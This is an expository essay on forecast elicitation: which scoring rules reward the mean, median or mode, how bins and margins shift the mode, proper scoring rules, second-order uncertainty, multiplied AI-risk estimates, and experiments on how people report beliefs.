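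The median loses its advantage over the mode if the judge never observes the quantity being forecast. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator who asks a drug company what fraction of patients a drug helps, and who can check the answer only by testing the drug on a few patients herself. With one patient, she can reward the company for reporting the mean of its beliefs about that fraction, and with two she can also elicit the variance. No finite number of patients lets her elicit the median or the mode. This matters for hidden quantities such as a true failure rate, and much less for a milestone that everyone can see has been reached.

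### A prize for coming close

A judge who can't reward the mode itself can pay for any report that lands within c years of the outcome. The forecaster then wants the window from x − c to x + c that contains the most probability. Moving the window slightly later gains probability at its far end and loses it at its near end, so the best window has the same density at both ends. For a lognormal, two dates have the same density when their product equals the mode squared. This gives

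(x − c)(x + c) = 1.84², so x = √(c² + 1.84²).

| Margin | Best report (years) | Window (years from now) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.84 | 1.84 ± 1 day | 0.07% |
| 1 month | 1.84 | 1.76 to 1.92 | 2.2% |
| 1 year | 2.09 | 1.09 to 3.09 | 25% |
| 2 years | 2.72 | 0.72 to 4.72 | 45% |
| 5 years | 5.33 | 0.33 to 10.33 | 76% |

Statisticians call the best window a *modal interval*, and the prize rewards reporting its midpoint. Textbooks sometimes say informally that it rewards the mode, which is roughly right for a margin of a month but badly wrong for a margin of five years, where the best report is already later than the median. With a margin of ten years, the best report would be 10.2 years, later than the mean, because the best window starts almost immediately and its midpoint is hardly more than the margin itself. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the hit-or-miss score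 is again essentially the only rule that rewards this midpoint, so a judge can't fix the problem by choosing a different formula.

The table also shows what Gneiting means when he calls the mode "asymptotically elicitable". Each margin has a midpoint that a rule can reward, and these midpoints approach the mode as the margin shrinks. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) gives a formal definition, which requires a sequence of elicitable summaries that converges to the target for every belief under consideration. The rule stops working at a margin of exactly zero, and just above zero it rarely rewards the forecaster. With a one-day margin, it does so about once in 1,400 attempts.

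Dimitriadis and colleagues also replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth one, such as a bell curve of fixed width, so that a report scores the most for an exact hit and gradually less the further it misses. The smooth version has the same limit and is easier to handle statistically, which they needed to test whether a set of forecasts could be modes.

Instead of fixing the width of the window, a forecaster might fix the probability and report the shortest window that has, say, an 80% chance of containing the arrival. In the example this runs from 0.3 to 11.7 years, while the more familiar range between the 10% and 90% quantiles runs from 1.4 to 18. Brehmer and Gneiting show that no rule can reward the shortest window across many realistic classes of belief, though the question is still open for some smooth classes. Their simplest counterexample resembles the "latest possible date", which no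 rule can reward either. The shortest window is one year under one belief and two years under another, and it is two years under every mixture of them, however little weight the second belief gets. Brehmer and Gneiting recommend the quantile range, since a rule can reward both of its ends. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, let the forecaster choose the interval and base the payment on how well it compares with the outcome. They report that the method performed well in economic experiments.

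### How bins and scales move the mode

A list of years solves the problem of continuous time, but somebody has to decide how to divide time into a list. The lognormal example gives a different answer for each choice:

| Bins | Likeliest bin | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 to 2 years from now (12.6%) | 2 to 3 (12.5%) |
| Two years | 2 to 4 (23.2%) | 0 to 2 (18.0%) |
| Five years | 0 to 5 (50.0%) | 5 to 10 (25.6%) |
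| Doubling: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on | 4 to 8 (26.9%) | 2 to 4 (23.2%) |

The most likely single year falls outside the most likely two-year bin. The same forecaster would look much more cautious on a questionnaire with answers such as "1 to 2 years", "2 to 4 years" and "4 to 8 years" than on one that asked for a calendar year.

The mode also depends on where the bins start. If she makes the forecast on 1 January 2027, her most likely calendar year is 2028. If she has exactly the same beliefs about the remaining wait on 1 July 2027, her most likely year is 2029, with a probability of 13.0% against 10.4% for 2028. Her median moves by six months, from the start of 2032 to the middle, so it falls in the same calendar year both times.

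Bins that double in width are equal steps on a logarithmic axis, where the example peaks at 5 years instead of 1.84. The density per unit of log time is t · f(t), and multiplying by t moves the peak later. A forecaster could also consider the average speed of progress, which is 1/T of the distance per year if the milestone takes T years. Her most likely speed is 7.4% of the distance per year, which corresponds to 13.6 years. The same beliefs have a "most likely" value of 1.84, 5 or 13.6 years, depending on whether she considers time, log time or speed. The median corresponds to 5 years in all three cases, even though using speed reverses the order of the outcomes.

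A prize for coming close has the same dependence. Gneiting describes a proposal by Henderson, Jones and Stare to count a prediction of how long a patient will live as good if it is right within a chosen factor, often two. With a factor of two, a prediction of two months is good if the patient dies between one and four months later. This rule rewards reporting the midpoint, on a log time scale, of the window most likely to contain the outcome. In the AI example, the best report is 5 years whatever the factor, and with a factor of two it wins 51% of the time. If a judge says only that forecasts should be "close", the forecaster has to choose between reporting about 2 years and reporting 5.

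### Does the impossibility matter for ordinary beliefs?

The impossibility may be harmless in practice, because real forecasters don't believe in three-minute spikes. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler partly agree, and question the 2014 result's relevance to applied science because most applied work can assume a continuous density or a single peak. Their own theorem covers those cases, but its proof needs beliefs that are nearly flat around the peak.

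A judge who assumes more about the shape of beliefs can recover the mode. Gneiting cites a 1969 result by Granger for beliefs that are symmetric with a single peak. The mean, median and mode of such beliefs are equal, so squared error rewards all three. If every belief is lognormal, the judge can ask for two quantiles and calculate the mode from them. For example, a 10% quantile of 1.39 years and a median of 5 years imply a σ of 1 and a mode of 1.84 years. But this mode depends largely on the assumed curve. A forecaster whose belief has the same two quantiles but a different shape could have a mode years away from 1.84.

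When a distribution has two peaks of similar height, rewarding reports that fall within a set margin of the outcome can fail to favour the mode, even in large samples. Dearborn and Frongillo repeated a simulation of Heinrich's in which three quarters of the outcomes come from a broad bell curve centred on 2 and one quarter from a narrow one centred on −2. The narrow peak is about 3% higher, so the mode is close to −2. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 10,000 outcomes and found the report that was within the margin of the most outcomes. With a margin of 0.1, this report was closer to the mode than to the other peak in only 447 trials, and smaller margins did slightly worse. The best windows around the two peaks contain on average about 408 and 399 of the 10,000 outcomes, and random variation can easily outweigh a difference of nine. With a margin of 0.5, the best report was never closer to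 the mode. More data wouldn't have helped, because a window that wide contains 19.6% of the outcomes at the broad peak and 17.7% at the narrow one.

Shrinking the margin as data accumulate avoids that second problem but requires many forecasts. For the tests of Dimitriadis and colleagues, precision grows at best with roughly the 2/7 power of the number of forecasts, compared with the square root for tests of means and medians. Doubling the precision therefore takes about 11 times as many forecasts instead of four. Hardly anyone has made enough forecasts about AI milestones for this to be practical.

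The forecaster's incentive is also weak where her probability distribution is nearly flat. In the lognormal example, with a $100 prize for the right year, naming the second year instead of the third raises her expected winnings by only ten cents, even though it changes the date her readers see by a year.

The reply is therefore right about the theorem but too optimistic about the mode. No rule exists for the exact peak, but this matters little because someone running a contest can publish a list of years or a margin and pay for hits. The choice of list or margin has much more effect on what the forecaster reports. Readers can't safely compare a published "most likely year" with anybody else's unless it comes with its bin width.

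## What is rewarded when the forecast is a probability?

Many AI forecasts answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a milestone will arrive within ten years. These questions have only two possible outcomes, so nobody has to choose a bin width. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and the chance of "yes" is p, the mean is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The median and mode are both 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below. In the lognormal example, the milestone has a 76% chance of arriving within ten years, so the mean is 0.76 and the median and mode are both 1.

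A judge who wants a probability needs a rule that rewards the mean. A rule that rewards the median or the mode gives forecasters a reason to answer yes or no, even if they have thought carefully about the difference between 60% and 95%.

### The Brier, log and linear scores

Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes and q the one she reports. The *Brier score* is the squared error, (q − y)², and its expected value is

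p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is the earlier formula for squared error, with mean p and variance p(1 − p), so she should report the probability she believes.

The *log score* is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, and here a higher score is better. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is again p.

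Absolute error, also called the *linear score*, behaves differently. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

which is a straight line in q. If p is below one half, the line slopes upwards and the best report is 0. If p is above one half, the best report is 1, so a forecaster who believes 51% should say 100%.

Plain accuracy turns each report into a yes or a no, usually with 50% as the dividing line, and counts how many are right. Every report on the same side of the line earns the same score, so an honest report does no better or worse than one exaggerated in the same direction. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the probability one believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, accuracy is only proper, and absolute error is neither. The table gives the expected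 scores of someone who believes an event has a 12.2% chance.

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.122 | −∞ | 0.122 | 87.8% |
| 1% | 0.120 | −0.571 | 0.130 | 87.8% |
| 5% | 0.112 | −0.411 | 0.160 | 87.8% |
| 12.2% | 0.107 | −0.371 | 0.214 | 87.8% |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 12.2% |

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, use a similar example to criticise benchmarks that rank AI forecasters by accuracy. An event has a true probability of 60%. Alice reports 60% and Bob reports 100%. Both forecasts count as "yes", so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

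All strictly proper rules give the best expected score to the same report, but they differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes. Saying 1% when you believe 12.2% adds 0.0125 to the expected Brier score, the same as saying 61.2% when you believe 50%. The log score penalizes the first mistake almost eight times as heavily as the second. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better average, about 0.10. A judge who cares about unlikely disasters has a reason to prefer the log score, or at least to score those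 questions separately.

Judges also look at *calibration*, which means that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Ranking people by calibration alone can reward forecasters who know very little. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives five front-runners, including the eventual pope, 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each. The second forecaster is less well calibrated on this tiny sample but gives a more useful forecast and has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

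Even a strictly proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability that the judge will record an event as having happened, which may differ from the probability that it happens. If the judge records the wrong answer 2% of the time, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 1% chance should report about 3%, since 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0296. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated way of settling questions. Human extinction is a harder case because nobody could collect a prize afterwards, so a forecaster who cares only about prizes she can spend should report 0%.

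### When the forecaster is unsure of the probability

Suppose a forecaster is considering the chance of a catastrophe from AI and can't decide between three models of how things will go. She gives 45% weight to a model that puts the chance at 1%, 35% to one that puts it at 5%, and 20% to one that puts it at 50%. The mean of these probabilities is

0.45 × 1% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.20 × 50% = 12.2%.

Her median for the probability is 5%, because the cumulative weight passes one half there, and her mode is 1%. The median and mode of the outcome itself are both 0, meaning "no catastrophe".

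Now let S(q, 1) be the score for reporting q if the catastrophe happens and S(q, 0) the score if it doesn't. Under the first model her expected score is 0.01·S(q, 1) + 0.99·S(q, 0), and the other two have the same form. Averaging the three by their weights gives

0.122·S(q, 1) + 0.878·S(q, 0).

A second forecaster, who has only one model and is sure that the chance is 12.2%, would use the same formula, so any given report has the same expected score for both forecasters. Under a strictly proper rule, 12.2% is the only report with the best expected score for the second forecaster, and therefore for the first.

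This also shows that no rule for scoring this single event can reward the median or the mode of her three models. A judge could invent a rule under which she should say 5%, but the second forecaster should then say 5% too, even though 5% appears nowhere in that person's beliefs. Likewise, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 12.2 cents to either of them.

### Why one outcome can't reward an honest spread

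A judge might want the three models and their weights as well as the 12.2%. Machine-learning researchers call such a report a *second-order* forecast, a distribution over probabilities. They call the doubt it expresses *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, unlike the *aleatoric* uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Several groups have tried to train AI models to make these forecasts by scoring them against ordinary outcomes.

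One natural attempt is to take the average Brier score over the reported distribution. If that distribution has a mean of m and a variance of v, the result is

(m − y)² + v.

The forecaster can always lower her expected penalty by claiming less doubt than she has. Her three probabilities have a variance of 0.036, so her expected penalty is 0.143 if she reports honestly and 0.107 if she falsely claims to be certain of 12.2%. Designers have responded by adding a second penalty for reports that are too narrow. But the forecaster then widens her report until the two penalties balance, so its width depends on how large the designer made the second penalty.

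In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that no penalty seems to avoid both faults. The example of the two forecasters above proves this for strictly proper rules. The forecasters hold different second-order beliefs but have the same expected score for every possible report, so no such rule can make honesty the only best choice for each of them.

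According to the paper's theorem for yes-or-no outcomes, certain continuous penalties cannot be proper even in the weak sense, which requires only that honesty tie for best. As stated, this is too strong, because the Brier score of the reported mean meets the theorem's first set of conditions and is proper in the weak sense. However, that score ignores the spread, so it doesn't help a judge who wants to know the spread.

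Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the forecaster's report, which is a distribution over probabilities, and the outcome the judge sees, which is only a 0 or a 1. To score the report properly, the judge would need to observe probabilities, which nobody can do. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty has to come from a prior, the beliefs a learner starts with, and that the choice of prior will affect how uncertain the learner ends up.

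We can get round this if the same unknown probability, p, produces two independent outcomes. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes training a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question. The chance that both events happen is the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p. The forecaster with three models should give a 5.1% chance to both events happening, while the one who is certain of 12.2% should give 1.5%. An ordinary Brier or log score on the pair rewards each forecaster for reporting its own figure.

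The title refers to cheating, which here means seeing the first answer before predicting the second. A forecaster who knows the probability gains nothing from this and stays at 12.2%. If the first answer is a catastrophe, the forecaster with three models should move to 41.7%, because that outcome is strong evidence for the 50% model. The method suits questions with many acceptable answers, but nobody could observe a second outcome after an existential catastrophe. As in the drug-trial example of Azrieli and colleagues, a second outcome reveals the variance of the hidden probability but not its median or mode.

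*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test instead of a reward. A model is "epistemically calibrated" in Hoarau's sense if, across all the cases where it gives a particular second-order forecast, the event happens as often as the mean of that forecast implies. When the forecast puts weights of 45%, 35% and 20% on our three probabilities, the event should happen 12.2% of the time. The test can expose a model whose averages are right overall but wrong in the cases where it reports the most doubt. It can't show which spread is honest, because a model that reported 12.2% with no spread in the same cases would also pass. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

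### Risk estimates made by multiplying steps

Some of the best-known estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are made by splitting the path to disaster into steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand the strategic value of power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Each probability below assumes that the previous steps have happened, and every step has a deadline of 2070.

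| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
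| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would raise it by a percentage point or two to cover catastrophes that don't involve every step, and the overall estimate in a note from May 2022 is above 10%.

Each step has one number, so the table doesn't show how unsure Carlsmith is about any of them. Suppose that each of the two 40% steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 70%, independently of the other. The overall risk then has a one-quarter chance of being 0.3%, a one-half chance of being 2.2%, and a one-quarter chance of being 15.7%. The mean is still 5.1%, but the median falls to 2.2%. Uncertainty about independent steps generally has this effect. The mean of the product still equals the product of the means, but a low probability at any one step keeps the overall risk low, because the product can't exceed that probability however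 high the others are.

The two steps are probably not independent, though. If the same hidden facts make both steps likely or both unlikely, the risk is either 0.3% or 15.7%, and the mean rises to 8.0%. A forecaster who believed this should not have entered 40% for the fifth step, because learning that the third step had come true would raise her weight on the high value to 87.5% and her probability for the fifth step to 62.5%. Carlsmith warns that people may find this kind of updating hard to imagine, and that adding steps tends to lower the answer if people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability.

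In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates tried to measure the doubt by asking 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probabilities of six similar steps, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence has been invented. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humanity has seen no alien civilisations.

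| Summary of the survey | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average answer when asked directly | 23.2% |
| Product of the average answers for each step | 18.7% |
| Mean of the 5,000 products | 9.6% |
| Median of the 5,000 products | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The mean is more than three times the median. About 51% of products are below 3%, but about 5% are 50% or higher, and these alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The figure in the last row comes from turning each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the average back to a probability. Bates uses this as the headline figure and presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account.

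That explanation covers only part of the fall, because it doesn't account for the drop from 18.7% to the ordinary mean of 9.6%. Drawing the answers independently gives an ordinary mean close to the product of the questions' ordinary means, which is about 9.7%. The 18.7% came from multiplying geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. The independent draws also mix optimists' answers with pessimists'. If one person answers 30% to all six questions and another answers 90%, their own products are 0.07% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 4.7%. In the survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a mean of 17.3% and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3%.

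### The case for each headline

The mean is the relevant number for anyone who has to act before learning which model is right. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 8 units would prevent it. With the three models above, the mean probability is 12.2%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 12.2 units and the precaution is worth buying. A planner who used the median of 5% would decline it, which would raise the expected cost by 4.2 units.

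Bates argues that the average can describe an outcome that never occurs, using an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. This is a good reason not to summarise a count by its mean. The argument applies poorly to catastrophe, because the question is whether something happens, and the probability of that is an average over the models. In the coin example too, the probability of seeing no aliens is 50%, the average of 0% and 100%.

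The median is useful for a different purpose, judging whether the risk is more likely than not to be below some level. Bates wants funders to prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, and to spend more on finding out which they are in. The example supports this, because if the planner could learn the right model first, she would buy the precaution only under the 50% model, and her expected cost would fall from 8 units to 3.8. But she needs all three probabilities and their weights to work that out, so the example is a better argument for publishing the distribution than for replacing 12.2% with 5%. Bates also says the distribution matters more than any single figure.

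The geometric mean of odds gives 4.3% for the three models. The argument for using it is strongest when the probabilities come from different people, because each may have evidence the others lack, and combining their forecasts doesn't require treating one person as correct and the rest as wrong. Here, though, the three models are rival accounts of the world that one forecaster is considering, so the weighted mean follows from the laws of probability.

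The mode has the weakest case. It identifies the model she finds most credible, which is useful if she has to pick one to study in detail, but she gives that model less than half the weight. The mode also depends on how she lists her models, much as the most likely year depends on the bins. If she splits the 1% model's weight equally between two versions of it, at 0.9% and 1.1%, the mode moves from 1% to 5%, while the mean and the median don't change.

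## What number do people give?

The calculations so far assume that forecasters understand the scoring rule, want the best expected score and can work out how to get it. Experimenters can test this assumption by showing people a known distribution, such as an urn with a stated mix of balls, and comparing their reports with the number that has the best expected score. In these tests, people do fairly well when the rule rewards the mode or the median, but have more trouble when it rewards the mean. When the instructions ask only for a forecast, most people give a number near the mode.

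### Paying for a particular number

In *Mode, Median, and Mean as Optimal Strategies* (1964), Peterson and Miller asked people to predict draws from a skewed distribution and paid them under rules that made the mode, the median or the mean the best prediction. People learned to report the mode and the median when those numbers paid best. When the mean paid best, their predictions moved towards the median.

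The mode and the median are probably easier to learn from experience than the mean. The mode is the value that comes up most often, and a person can find the median by checking whether more outcomes land above her prediction than below it. To find the mean, she has to track how far each outcome lands from her prediction, and rare distant outcomes count heavily. Scoring by squared error also does little to correct her if she settles on the median, because predicting the median raises the expected penalty by only 9% in the lognormal example.

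Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, compared two proper rules with an improper one. They showed 48 Princeton students the records of a game in which two players repeatedly choose green or red, and asked for the probability of each colour before every move. A third of the students worked under each rule. If p is the probability that a student gave to the colour the player then chose, the payments in dollars were as follows:

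- quadratic: 1 − (1 − p)²
- logarithmic: 1 + 0.45 ln p
- linear: p

The quadratic payment is one dollar minus the Brier score. The linear payment is one dollar minus the absolute error, and it rewards extreme reports. Students under the linear rule often reported 0% or 100%, as the theory predicts, and their forecasts were poorly calibrated.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules both reward honesty, so they should have produced the same forecasts, but forecasts under the logarithmic rule were closer to 50%. This may be partly because Palfrey and Wang let students under that rule report only probabilities between 10% and 90%, to avoid scores of minus infinity.

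### Why honesty can be a gamble

Reporting honestly gives the highest expected payment under a proper rule, but the actual payment can vary a lot. Suppose a computer in an experiment picks a red or blue urn, and a participant believes there is an 80% chance that it picked red. She reports a probability q for red and receives $8 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the urn is red and $8 × (1 − q²) if it is blue. Reporting 80% earns her either $7.68 or $2.88, for an expected $6.72, while reporting 50% earns her $6 in either case.

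A risk-averse person accepts a lower average payment to narrow the gap between the possible payments. Economists model this with a utility curve that flattens as the payment grows, so losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining a dollar raises it. If the person who believes 80% has a utility equal to the square root of the payment, her best report is about 74%. She then gets $7.45 or $3.65, and her average falls by only three cents. Someone with the same utility curve who gives a catastrophe a 12.2% chance would report about 19%. Under Palfrey and Wang's logarithmic payment, the person who believes 80% would report about 73%, so this degree of risk aversion would not explain much of the difference they found between the two proper rules.

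Risk aversion also affects point forecasts of dates. Suppose a judge pays $20 minus $1 for every year of error, and counts any arrival later than 20 years as 20. A forecaster who cares only about the average payment reports the median, which is 5 years in the lognormal example. A risk-averse forecaster with square-root utility reports about 5.6 years, because her lowest payments come when the milestone arrives very late, and a later report raises those payments.

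### Payment in lottery chances

Experimenters can remove this motive by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. The participant above would win either the full $8 or nothing, rather than a share proportional to her score. Her chance of winning would be 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if her Brier score is below that number.

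There are now only two possible payments. If u is her utility and P her overall chance of winning, her expected utility is

P · u($8) + (1 − P) · u($0).

This rises in a straight line with P, whatever the shape of u, so she should maximise P. Since P equals 1 minus her expected Brier score, her best report is again the probability she believes, whether she avoids risk or seeks it. Economists call this the *binarized scoring rule*, and a 2013 paper by Hossain and Okui did much to popularise it. The argument assumes that people treat a chance of a chance as a single overall chance. On whether they do, *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) lists three earlier papers with evidence that lottery payment makes people behave as if neutral about risk, and two with evidence against this.

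Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the method on probabilities shown on screen, so every participant could see the right answer. A computer picked a red or a blue urn with a stated chance, and participants reported how likely red was. The table shows their chances of winning the $8 when red has an 80% chance.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
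|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

One group of participants could see, for any report, their chance of winning in each case. Many reported a number other than the stated probability, usually one closer to 50%. A second group, which did not see these figures, gave far fewer false reports, and its errors had no systematic direction. A third group learned the figures gradually from feedback after each round. Its false reports were as rare as the second group's at first, but became as common as the first group's.

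The table suggests why. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. That looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. When Danz and colleagues gave a fourth group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, the pull towards 50% disappeared, although false reports remained common. A report that is ten points off also lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point. Shading a report towards 50% looks even better when beliefs are extreme. Someone who is 99% sure of red can report 89% and raise her chance of winning in the blue case from 2% to 21%, while barely lowering it in the red case. A forecaster who puts a disaster at 1% faces the same temptation to say 11%.

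In a further test, Danz and colleagues showed people the pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs, told them the probability of red, and asked which pair they wanted. Most people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and their choices again tended towards the centre.

The distortion was large enough to change a substantive finding. Niederle and Vesterlund reported in 2007 that men are more overconfident than women, and that this partly explains why men enter competitions more often. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with lottery payment and got the same result when they withheld the figures. When they displayed the figures, the gap between men and women disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

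Gneiting's two remedies were to announce the scoring rule or to name the summary wanted, such as the mean or median. Announcing the rule helps forecasters who can calculate with it, but the payoff figures did the students in this experiment more harm than good. A plain assurance that honest reports give the best chance of winning would have served them better. Incentives can still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no payment.

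### Several point forecasts at once

Eyting and Schmidt avoid both probabilities and complicated formulas. They ask for several point forecasts of the same quantity and pay for each one under a different version of the quantile loss, which penalizes misses on one side more than misses on the other. In their example, a person who expects a project to take 10 days says 12 if the penalty is larger for finishing late and 8 if it is larger for finishing early. She reports quantiles of her beliefs without needing to know the word. They pay in lottery chances because a risk-averse person paid in cash would exaggerate her uncertainty. The largest losses on a low quantile come from outcomes below it, so she would report it too low to limit them, and she would report a high quantile too high to limit the losses from outcomes above it.

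They compared this method with the usual one, in which people assign probabilities to intervals the experimenter chose. Participants gave beliefs about five quantities, some symmetric and some skewed, before and after receiving more information. Neither method was better on every measure. With several point forecasts, people finished faster and found the task easier, and their later decisions agreed better with their reported beliefs. Their reports were also more accurate when different participants had different information.

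The intervals seem to have worked as anchors. In a separate experiment, Eyting and Schmidt changed the position and length of the intervals, and this strongly affected the mean and spread of the distributions people reported. The choice of intervals therefore determines which interval is the most likely and can also change the probabilities people give to outcomes, perhaps because they take the intervals as a hint about which outcomes are reasonable.

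### What people give as a "best guess"

Most requests for a forecast come with no payment rule, or with one that the forecaster never sees. In *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, Kröger and Pierrot (2019) gave people known distributions whose mean, median and mode differed, and asked for their best guess of the next random draw. Most answers were close to one of the three, and the majority matched the mode. Almost 60% of the forecasts were based on a numerical value such as the mean or the mode, and only 5% on a percentile such as the median. In Jørgensen's survey of software developers, 5% said that their estimates were medians.

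The mode suits the question as asked, because somebody guessing a single draw may imagine being either right or wrong, as under a hit-or-miss score. Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions*, then varied the wording to see whether it would change people's answers.

| What participants had to report | Where their answers fell |
|---|---|
| A guess of the next draw | Mostly near the mode |
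| One guess, as close as possible to the next six draws | Still mostly near the mode, but more often at the mean or median than with one draw |
| The mean of the next six draws | Moved towards the mean |
| The median of the next six draws | Moved towards the median |

Asking about six draws instead of one doesn't change the best single number to report, under any rule that adds up the penalties for the separate draws. The new wording may have made people think about distance from several outcomes, whereas "the next draw" suggests one outcome to hit. Even so, most people stayed near the mode, and only naming the mean or the median produced a clear shift towards it.

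When Kröger and Pierrot named the summary they wanted, people with better number skills and people with more practice at the task adjusted their answers more precisely. Number skills did not explain people's guesses of the next draw. A numerate forecaster is therefore better at giving the median on request, but her guess is no more predictable than anyone else's when no summary is named.

People also misjudge the distribution they are summarising, particularly when it results from multiplication. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) ran paid experiments on quantities that grow by a random percentage each period, which makes their later values right-skewed. A large majority of participants strongly underestimated the skew or ignored it, and placed the median and the mode too close to the centre of the distribution. The earlier example of a five-year wait that three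 separate factors can each double or halve has the same kind of skew. The average wait is 9.8 years, but half the time the wait is two and a half years or less. A forecaster who overlooks the compounding may believe she is reporting a median but give a number much closer to the mean.

### Professional forecasters and their own distributions

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't observe a forecaster's true distribution, but some surveys ask forecasters to report one. The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects both a single prediction and a set of interval probabilities for US economic growth and inflation, so researchers can compare the two for each person. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, found that most predictions were quite close to the centre of the forecaster's own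 distribution. Predictions that differed from the mean, median and mode tended to be more favourable about the economy than all three.

Interval probabilities can't show which of the three a forecaster used. Suppose an economist gives a 20% chance to growth between 1% and 2%, 50% to between 2% and 3%, and 30% to between 3% and 4%. Her median is between 2% and 3%, and so is her mode if she means the most likely interval. Her mean could be anywhere from 2.1% to 3.1%, depending on where the outcomes fall within each interval. A point forecast of 2.5% could therefore be any of the three. A forecast of 3.4% is too high to be any of them, and is an example of the favourable gap that Engelberg and colleagues describe.

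A preference for one kind of average over another can't explain a gap like that. The forecaster may have reasons to err on one side, like the regulator who thought being unprepared was worse than preparing too soon. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, a 2008 analysis of macroeconomic forecasters found that their forecasts fit an *expectile* with a parameter of about 0.4. An expectile is the best report when squared errors count more on one side than on the other, here with weights of roughly 40 to 60.

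### Working out the summary from the errors

When a survey collects only a single number for each forecast, comparing the forecasts with the outcomes may reveal whether they were means, medians or modes. Dimitriadis and colleagues built a test for this, based on the different patterns of errors that the three produce. To see the patterns, suppose a forecaster made thousands of forecasts with the same beliefs as in the lognormal example, and those beliefs were correct.

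| If she reports the | Average of outcome minus forecast | Outcomes later than the forecast | Outcomes close to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (1.84 years) | 6.4 years | 84% | As common just after it as just before |
| Median (5 years) | 3.2 years | 50% | More common just before it |
| Mean (8.24 years) | 0 | 31% | More common just before it |

The mean, median and mode each pass only one of three checks. If a forecast is the mean, its errors average out to zero. If it is the median, outcomes fall above and below it equally often. If it is the mode, outcomes are densest there, so near misses are about equally common in both directions. For the mode, Dimitriadis and colleagues use the smooth, shrinking margin described earlier, because no scoring rule rewards the exact peak.

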